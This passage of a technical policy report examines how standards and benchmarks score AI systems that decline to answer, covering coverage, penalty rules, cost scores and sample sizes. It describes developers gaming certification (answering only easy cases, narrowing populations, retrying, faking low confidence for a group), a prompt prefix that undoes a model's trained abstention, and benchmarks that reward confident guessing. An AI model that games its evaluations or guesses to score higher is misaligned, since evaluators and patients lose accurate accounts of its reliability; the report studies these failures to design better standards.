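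The Act does not specify which cases belong in the accuracy figure, so a provider could declare accuracy on answered cases and leave out coverage. Article 13 does not clearly require the provider to disclose coverage either. If poor lighting makes a system decline half its cases, accuracy on the other half may not change, and the provider could argue that there is no effect on accuracy to disclose.

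The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline for the harmonized standards, the technical documents that would define "appropriate" accuracy in terms a company can test. Under either timetable, makers of AI medical devices do not yet have to meet these duties.

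The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must document how they evaluated them and what they found, but the Act doesn't require them to report the share of questions a model declines.

In the United States, a 2021 NIST report on explainable AI lists "knowledge limits" as one of four principles. The principle is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. This covers both novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. Under NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, organizations should also document a system's knowledge limits. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a measure of how often a system declines or whether it declines the right cases.

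The FDA convened outside advisers in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, and it plans to issue a draft guidance on generative AI. Neither step binds manufacturers. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which includes advice on analyzing rejected cases, is still the closest it has come to asking for coverage, the share of cases a device answers.

### Why guessing pays

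Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and report the share that are right. This measure, all-case accuracy, favors answering over declining. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting credit, but it gets none for saying it doesn't know.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because most benchmarks don't reward declining to answer. Developers choose and tune models by their test scores, so they favor models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to an answer rated fair that contained invented facts. Most of the researchers were from OpenAI, whose own models also make things up. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled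 *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

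### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so a model that is 80% sure should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. With a penalty of 9 the threshold is 90%, and the same model would lose a full point on average by answering. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

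Here is the rule applied to the hypothetical screening program with one hundred cases, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 100 answered | 90 answered | 75 answered | 50 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | **88** | 82 | 71 | 49 |
| 1 | 50% | **76** | 74 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 52 | 58 | **59** | 46 |
| 9 | 90% | −20 | 10 | 35 | **40** |

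The best setting changes with the penalty because the groups of cases differ in difficulty. The program gets 60% of the last ten cases right, so answering them raises its score at a penalty of 1 but lowers it at 3. It gets 88% of the second-easiest group right, so answering those raises its score at a penalty of 3 but lowers it at 9.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the tester should state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often and one that declines more often can each score best under some penalty, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do, so a single model could in principle score best under every penalty. In practice, though, users rarely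 state how sure they want a chatbot to be.

To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025 and added a safeguard. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score at penalty 1, rule stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
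| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but a developer judged on accuracy would have left it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

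Some newer benchmarks have penalized errors from the start. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models from −100 to 100 on 6,000 questions, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the credit for a right one, so answering is worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% confident. Few patients would accept that threshold for a diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

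### Whether models follow the stated rule

The four leading models declined more often as the penalty rose, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found almost no such response in smaller open models. Moon gave 12 versions of four models short factual questions along with Kalai and colleagues' rule. Adding one line, which told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often as the threshold rose.

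A tester who saw only the 91% might have called these models cautious, when they were mostly reacting to the prompt's wording. Because the prompt works like a cut-off, a company could change the share of questions its product answers by editing a sentence, and nobody could predict the effect from the confidence threshold in that sentence. Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

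Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. Software prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert that judgment into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was below the threshold. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Most of these models have three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

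### "Indeterminate" as a right answer

Under a penalty rule, declining is never the right answer, but it scores better than a wrong one. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats declining as an answer that can be correct. It uses the same four verdicts as *READY or Not*, two of them "indeterminate", for 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a CT scan. If only one kidney measurement exists for those 48 hours and it shows no injury, the right verdict is "Indeterminate: Lack of Data". A system that says nothing, or returns no readable verdict, gets the case wrong.

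The 16 systems got between 65.3% and 76.1% of verdicts right, and all of them did worse on the cases they should have declined. They gave a definite verdict on 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases that the record couldn't settle, and an indeterminate verdict on 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases that it could settle. The published percentages are consistent with 150 cases that the record couldn't settle and 600 that it could, so coverage, here the share of cases answered yes or no, can be estimated.

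| System | Accuracy | Definite verdict when the record was insufficient | Indeterminate verdict when it was sufficient | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% (58/150) | 7.7% (46/600) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% (48/150) | 10.5% (63/600) | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% (32/150) | 11.2% (67/600) | 75% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% (83/150) | 10.5% (63/600) | 83% |

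A perfect system would have a coverage of 80%. MiniMax M3 came within three points of that, even though it answered more than half the cases it should have declined. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little, which is true of the rates. In absolute numbers, though, Claude Opus 5 abstained slightly too often, and its bigger problem was abstaining on the wrong cases. A coverage requirement would not have revealed that either system was declining the wrong cases.

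Three AI systems set most of the verdicts in the answer key by majority vote. Two of the models involved, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among those tested, which may have inflated their scores. Clinicians agreed with the key in 64 of 70 sampled cases, but they worked from the AI systems' reports and did not search the records themselves.

An abstention can also be right by luck. In one case, nobody had tested a patient's abdominal fluid for an infection, so the record did not show whether it was infected. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence of 78% or more. The other three correctly chose "Lack of Data", but completed none of the steps that the clinicians required for a sound investigation.

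### Asking a question first

A system that can ask for more information has more than one coverage figure. In Yang and Wu's test, where models could ask for one more fact, Qwen diagnosed straight away in only 18.5% of the 200 situations, but the figure rose to 54.0% after its questions were answered. A company could truthfully quote whichever figure suited it.

| Qwen's options | Diagnosed | Right | Wrong | Answered-case accuracy |
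|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 68.5% | 52.5% | 16.0% | 77% |
| Diagnose, ask or hand over | 54.0% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 72% |

The extra option lowered both coverage and accuracy on answered cases. With it, Qwen no longer reached the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had got right without it. Of the 32 cases it had got wrong, 14 became right or went to a clinician. It is unclear whether Qwen asked useful questions, because it reached the right diagnosis 43.8% of the time after choosing its own question and 38.1% after receiving a random fact, a gap that could be due to chance. The study has no answer key for when a case should go to a clinician, so it can't show how many handovers were appropriate.

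### What makes a language model harder to grade than a device

Canvas Dx computes a score, and its maker sets cut-offs on that score. A language model writes text, and its internal probabilities are for the next piece of text, not for the diagnosis that the text expresses, as Tang and Chen (2026) explain in *OmniMed-Jev*. They trained two versions of one medical model on the same images. One version writes its answer, and the other spreads probability over a list of possible answers. The second version's confidence matched its accuracy far better, with calibration error up to ten times lower, and its answers were about as good except at counting cells. The second design would give a regulator a usable cut-off again, but only for questions that come with a list of possible answers.

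Open questions have no such list, so someone has to judge each reply. Philipp and colleagues asked ten physicians and nine AI graders to mark language models' answers to 3,800 German medical questions, with the option to abstain. The physicians abstained more on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the best never did. A benchmark that relies on AI graders may therefore hide uncertainty in its own marking. Graders can also disagree about whether a reply is an abstention. When Moon gave the models the rule without the extra line, more than a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions did not state one in the first sentence.

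Many replies are neither an answer nor a refusal. A chatbot asked which medicines interact with a blood thinner might name four, miss two and advise checking with a pharmacist. Kalai and colleagues' simplest rule would count any reply with a false statement as an error, but they concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Hedges are a poor substitute for an explicit no-answer output. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a hedge was still only a weak warning of error. Some questions didn't make clear what they referred to. Of 471 attempts to answer those, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context first.

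The FDA could specify who Canvas Dx was for, and its predictive values apply to children like those in the study. A general chatbot has no defined group of eligible cases, so its coverage and accuracy depend on which questions the tester picks. On the clinical-audit test, the systems' average accuracy ranged from 37.1% on one type of question to 91.7% on another, and 14 of the 16 systems were best, or tied for best, on at least one type. A threshold can also fail on new questions. When Moon calibrated the outside threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at the 75% level, the score was worse than for never answering.

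Users can also try again after a model declines. A clinic retakes a photograph to get a better input, but someone who rephrases a question may only get around the model's tendency to decline. Moon trained one model to abstain, and it answered 1% of questions at the 75% threshold. When the words "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question, it answered at least 93%. Even without such an instruction, a user would have a 67% chance of getting an answer within five tries if a model declined the question 80% of the time and each new wording were an independent attempt. Real attempts are not independent, so testers would have to measure this directly, as they do in biometrics.

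Policy refusals also lower a model's coverage. Suppose a model receives 1,000 medical questions, declines 60 because it is unsure, and refuses 140 because its developer has banned questions about overdoses. Its coverage is 80%. If the developer lifts the ban, coverage could rise to 94% without the model knowing any more. A parent asking whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose gets no help whether the model is unsure or banned from answering. Under a penalty rule, both responses score zero, so a broad ban on a difficult topic would also protect the developer from losing points there. Testers can report the two separately only if the model gives its true reason for declining.

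## Ways a standard can credit or charge for unanswered cases

A regulator writing a standard for a system that can decline to answer has four main options, which differ in how they weigh wrong answers against missing ones. Researchers have proposed versions of all four. The comparison of these options and any safeguards without a named source are this report's analysis, not existing rules.

### Four standards

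Suppose *N* eligible people take a test. The system answers for *A* of them, and *E* of its answers are wrong.

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Error limit | *E* / *A* ≤ α, with coverage *A* / *N* published |
| Error limit with a coverage floor | *E* / *A* ≤ α and *A* / *N* ≥ *m* |
| All-case score | (*A* − *E*) / *N* ≥ *g* |
| Cost score | [*w* × *E* + *u* × (*N* − *A*)] / *N* ≤ *k* |

The regulator chooses the pass marks α, *m*, *g* and *k*. In the cost score, *w* is the penalty for a wrong answer and *u* is the penalty for a missing one.

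The FDA's goals for Canvas Dx were close to a plain error limit, and the polygraph association's rule adds a minimum share of cases answered. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a similar pair of requirements for AI-generated engineering work and asks the company to show both at a stated level of statistical confidence. Tan explains that the limit should apply to errors as a share of answers, because a system that never answered would meet a limit on errors as a share of all cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also combines a bound on error with a lower bound on how often the system answers.

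An all-case score applies a pass mark to the intention-to-diagnose count. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* uses that count in its main analysis of 300 masses in or near the ovaries, counting ChatGPT's inconclusive replies as errors. It also reports a second set of figures that excludes those replies.

The cost score goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare it with two other goals: the highest coverage under an error limit, and the lowest error at a required coverage. They prove that the best strategy for all three is to estimate the risk of error in each case and answer if the risk is below a cut-off. The choice of standard therefore mainly changes where the cut-off falls.

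Any limit on average error allows some much riskier answers, because reliable answers to easy cases bring the average down. The looser Canvas Dx cut-offs have the same weakness.

### The cut-off that costs imply

Chow's rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing and the system has probability *p* of being right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, while declining costs *u*. Answering is cheaper when

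(1 − *p*) × *w* < *u*,

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *u* / *w*.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule with the penalty for a wrong answer set to 1, so the system declines when its highest probability is at most 1 minus the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a missing one, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. If follow-up is harder to get and the penalty for a missing answer is 20, the cut-off falls to 80%. An all-case score penalizes wrong and missing answers equally, so its cut-off is zero. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for chatbot benchmarks applies Chow's rule on a different scale.

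The formula works only if the system's confidence is accurate. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested software that routes technical support requests. The penalty was 0 for a correct route, 1 for human review and 5 for a wrong route, so the formula gives a cut-off of 80%. But for a simple statistical classifier, the cut-off with the lowest average penalty, out of five tried on a calibration set, was 60%. On new tickets, the 60% cut-off reduced the average penalty from 0.763 to 0.472. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on about 46% of them, so no confidence cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A certifier should therefore test the decisions that a cut-off produces, even if the developer derived the cut-off correctly.

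### A cautious system and a talkative one

Two invented systems each receive the same 1,000 cases. The cautious one answers 600 and gets six wrong. The talkative one answers 950 and gets 38 wrong. Ignoring sampling error for now, the four standards give these results:

| Standard | Cautious | Talkative | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limit of 5% | 1.0%, passes | 4.0%, passes | Cautious, on error rate |
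| Same limit, coverage of at least 80% | 60%, fails | 95%, passes | Talkative |
| All-case score | 59.4% | 91.2% | Talkative |
| Cost per case, *w* = 100 and *u* = 5 | 2.60 | 4.05 | Cautious |
| Cost per case, *w* = 100 and *u* = 20 | 8.60 | 4.80 | Talkative |

The two systems perform equally well if a missing answer is 9.1% as bad as a wrong one. If they are the same software at two cut-offs, the setting that answers more cases adds 350 answers, of which 32 (9.1%) are wrong. Those extra answers are worth having only if having to follow up an unanswered case is more than 9.1% as bad as getting a wrong answer.

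Much of the cost of a missing answer depends on the people who take over. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of a system and its reviewers together as

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is coverage, *a* is answered-case accuracy and *h* is the share of unanswered cases that people resolve correctly. If *h* is 95%, the cautious system and its reviewers get 97.4% of cases right, compared with 96.0% for the talkative system and its reviewers. If a quarter of the unanswered patients never see a reviewer, *h* falls to about 71% and the order reverses, with 87.9% for the cautious system and 94.8% for the talkative one.

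*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) gives a real example, two methods for assessing answers in job interviews. The more cautious method gave verdicts on 71.30% of responses and had a disagreement rate of 1.95%, compared with 92.59% and 4.50% for the other. The paper notes that the methods gave verdicts on different sets of responses, so the two rates don't show which method assesses people better. A cost score avoids this problem because it counts every response in the test. The percentages are consistent with three disagreements in 154 verdicts and nine in 200, out of 216 responses. The cautious method withheld 46 more verdicts and had six fewer disagreements, which is a good trade only if a disagreement is more than about 7.7 times as bad as a handover. With so few disagreements, that ratio is very uncertain.

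An all-case score can also penalize a sensible decision to decline. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested software that sorts doctors' notes on bone and joint problems. When it labeled every note, its accuracy was 71.5%. When it passed 27.7% of the notes to a person, accuracy on the rest rose to 84.4%, but all-case accuracy fell to 61.0%. About 62% of the notes it passed on would have received a wrong label, so declining them makes sense if a wrong label is more than about 1.6 times as bad as having a person review a note.

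Some errors are more serious than others. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with separate penalties for a missed defect, a false alarm and a human review. The paper tests models that look for damage in drone photographs of power lines. A small version of the InternVL model raised false alarms on 70% of sound parts but never called a damaged part sound. A larger version raised almost no false alarms but missed 63% of the damage.

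If reviews are free, the small model is cheaper once a missed defect costs more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. If a review costs as much as a false alarm, that threshold is 2.7 times. Both figures assume that 38% of parts are damaged, as in the test. If 1% are damaged, which is closer to conditions on a real power line, the thresholds rise to about 109 and 148. A regulator who uses a cost score therefore has to publish the assumed prevalence along with the assumed costs.

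### How a developer could game each standard

*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) raises the possibility that regulators will one day require certificates for systems that can decline to answer, and that companies will then try to game the certificates. Each of the four standards has a different weak point.

A plain error limit rewards a system for answering only easy cases. The cautious system could answer only its 100 safest cases and still pass. The certifier should also establish the correct answers to the unanswered cases and have the system record the answers it would have given. Comparing the two shows whether the system is withholding likely errors or answers that are mostly right.

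The developer should also fix the cut-off before the test. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) analyzes the alternative, in which a vendor claims only that *some* permitted setting answers 90% of cases with at most 10% errors. To refute that claim, an auditor has to rule out every permitted setting, which takes more test cases as the choice of settings widens. Under Chatrath and colleagues' procedure, a company that fails may not adjust the cut-off and reuse the same test cases.

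**Guessing to reach the floor.** The cautious system needs 200 more answers to reach 80% coverage. With 800 answers, the 5% limit allows 40 errors, and the system has made only six, so it could get up to 34 of the 200 new answers (17%) wrong and stay within the limit. A second error limit that covers only the least confident answers would prevent this.

**Narrowing the eligible population.** Hard cases lower an all-case score whether or not the system answers them, so a developer can raise the score by excluding them. If a new restriction on the label removed 350 of the cautious system's 400 unanswered cases, its all-case accuracy would rise from 59.4% to 91.4%, just above the talkative system's. The test sample should represent the people clinics will use the product on, and the company should report everyone it excluded.

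**Retrying until an answer appears.** A score that penalizes missing answers may lead a developer to rerun the system until it answers. Retries can be legitimate. In *Diagnosing Clostridioides difficile infections with molecular diagnostics*, a laboratory test gave no clear result for 4.2% of 2,621 stool samples on the first run, and repeating it resolved them all. (These figures exclude 21 samples with invalid results.) But if software gives different outputs for the same input, retrying may only select a lucky run. The standard should limit the number of attempts and require separate accuracy figures for answers that needed a retry. It should not count repeated runs on one patient as extra patients.

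A company could also improve its cost score by arguing that follow-up is cheap. Testing the handover to human reviewers would guard against this, provided the test uses cases the system actually passes on, since reviewers may find these harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the minimum share of unanswered cases that people must resolve for a system to qualify. For an overall target of 95%, people would have to resolve 89% of the cautious system's unanswered cases, but only 76% of the talkative system's. A hospital could compare those figures with its own staff's performance.

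### Coverage by group

A system can meet an overall coverage floor while declining most cases from a small group. If coverage is 84% for nine tenths of patients and 44% for the rest, overall coverage is 80%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold declines most often for the smallest subgroups, which have little effect on overall coverage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that declining may even reduce accuracy for the groups a system already serves worst.

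Coverage by group should be checked again whenever the developer changes the cut-off, because groups with equal coverage at one cut-off may have unequal coverage at another. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every cut-off only if the distribution of confidence scores is the same in each group.

Unequal coverage between groups can have an innocent explanation. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies software that predicts how students will do on mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, the software declined between 19% and 22% of cases for each gender, but the rate rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions. A certifier could test this explanation by checking whether human experts also struggle with the declined cases.

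A company might also create a gap deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a lender could train a model to report artificially low confidence for a chosen group of applicants, then present the resulting refusals to decide as caution. The paper proposes that an auditor compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is usually right about a group but reports low confidence, the auditor has reason to investigate.

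### How many cases the test needs

An error limit applies only to answers, so a system that rarely answers provides little evidence about its errors. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) warns that estimates of the error rate on answered cases become unstable when a system answers very few of them. The certifier should therefore compare the limit with the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate instead of the observed rate.

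Suppose two companies each test their software on 500 people, and each observes an error rate of 2%. The limit is 5%.

| | High coverage | Low coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 20% |
| Answers | 450 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 2 |
| Upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

At 20% coverage, the second company would have to test 2,250 people to collect 450 answers. The system that answered 95% of cases in the earlier comparison would also fail if its figures came from a test of only 1,000 cases, because 38 errors in 950 answers give an upper limit of 5.2% on its error rate.

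A test needs the fewest answers when the system makes no errors. If all *n* answers are correct, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A 5% limit requires 59 correct answers. Tan calculates that a 1% limit requires 299 and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995, and that dividing the required number of answers by coverage (the share of cases the system answers) gives the approximate number of cases to test.

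When a condition is rare, low coverage greatly increases the number of participants a study needs. To show that its software misses at most 5% of the sick people it answers for, a company needs a study in which the software answers for at least 59 sick people and misses none. If 5% of participants are sick and the software answers for half of the sick participants, the study needs about 2,360 participants.

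Testing many cut-offs or groups further increases the number of answers needed. With a 5% limit on the error rate, *ShiftGuard* (2026) needs 171 error-free answers instead of 59, because its method divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among 315 tests. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that, with a 10% limit and a true error rate of 5%, a company needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of certifying one group. With fifty groups, it needs 450 answers in each, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%. A regulator could reasonably set pass marks for a few large groups and require only published figures for the others.

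A coverage floor also needs a confidence limit, but this one is calculated from all participants. If the software answers for 420 of 500 people (84%), the lower 95% confidence limit is about 81%, which meets an 80% floor.

### Whether high-stakes systems need a minimum coverage

Without a minimum coverage requirement, a system can have a very low error rate and still leave most people without an answer. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, notes that two common ways of setting the inconclusive range can produce high diagnostic certainty but exclude large groups. The small power-line model never called a damaged part sound, but it left 20.1% of the damaged parts unjudged. A utility told only that the model missed no defects might not send anyone to inspect the unjudged parts. Publishing coverage would warn a careful buyer,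 but patients and job applicants rarely choose the system that assesses them.

A floor on the share of cases answered is also easier to set than a cost for each unanswered case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that developers usually don't know the costs of errors, and proposes limiting how often a system declines instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that setting a cost doesn't control in advance how many cases go unanswered. A clinic needs to know that number to decide how many staff to have ready.

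The danger is that a floor will produce unsafe answers. *Second opinion needed* argues that medical AI should be able to say "I don't know" when it is very uncertain, so that doctors can collect more information or consult someone else. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for how much declining an error limit requires. If a system would be wrong on a share μ of cases when answering everyone, and the limit is α, it must decline at least

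(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The program with one hundred cases is wrong on 12% when it answers everyone. To meet a 6% limit, it must decline at least 6.4%, even if it could identify its own errors perfectly. A regulator who also required 95% coverage would be asking for the impossible. Real confidence scores are much less than perfect, and of the four settings in that example, the loosest that met the limit declined 25%.

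A developer who can't meet both a floor and an error limit has to improve the software or keep it off the market, so the two rules together don't force anyone to answer. But a developer just below the floor will be tempted to answer more of the doubtful cases, and a limit on average error may not prevent this, as the 200 extra answers from the cautious system showed. A floor is therefore much safer with a separate limit on errors among the least confident answers. Keeping a product off the market can also do harm if it would have helped some patients and left the others no worse off.

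Whether a standard should set a floor on the share of cases answered depends more on the alternatives for unanswered cases than on the stakes, since high stakes can make both wrong and missing answers more harmful. If radiologists already read every X-ray, software that clears only a fifth of them saves less work, but radiologists still read the rest, and a floor could exclude a useful product. If the software replaces the only reader in a clinic, as in eye screening, the case for a floor is much stronger. The aviation rules on availability follow the same reasoning.

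The minimum answer rate also has to allow for cases that nobody could decide. In Apple's study, cardiologists could not read the watch's traces for 9% of people with atrial fibrillation, so a 95% minimum for that group would have forced the software to guess. A certifier could ask independent experts to judge the inputs without seeing the software's output, then set the minimum below the share they could read.
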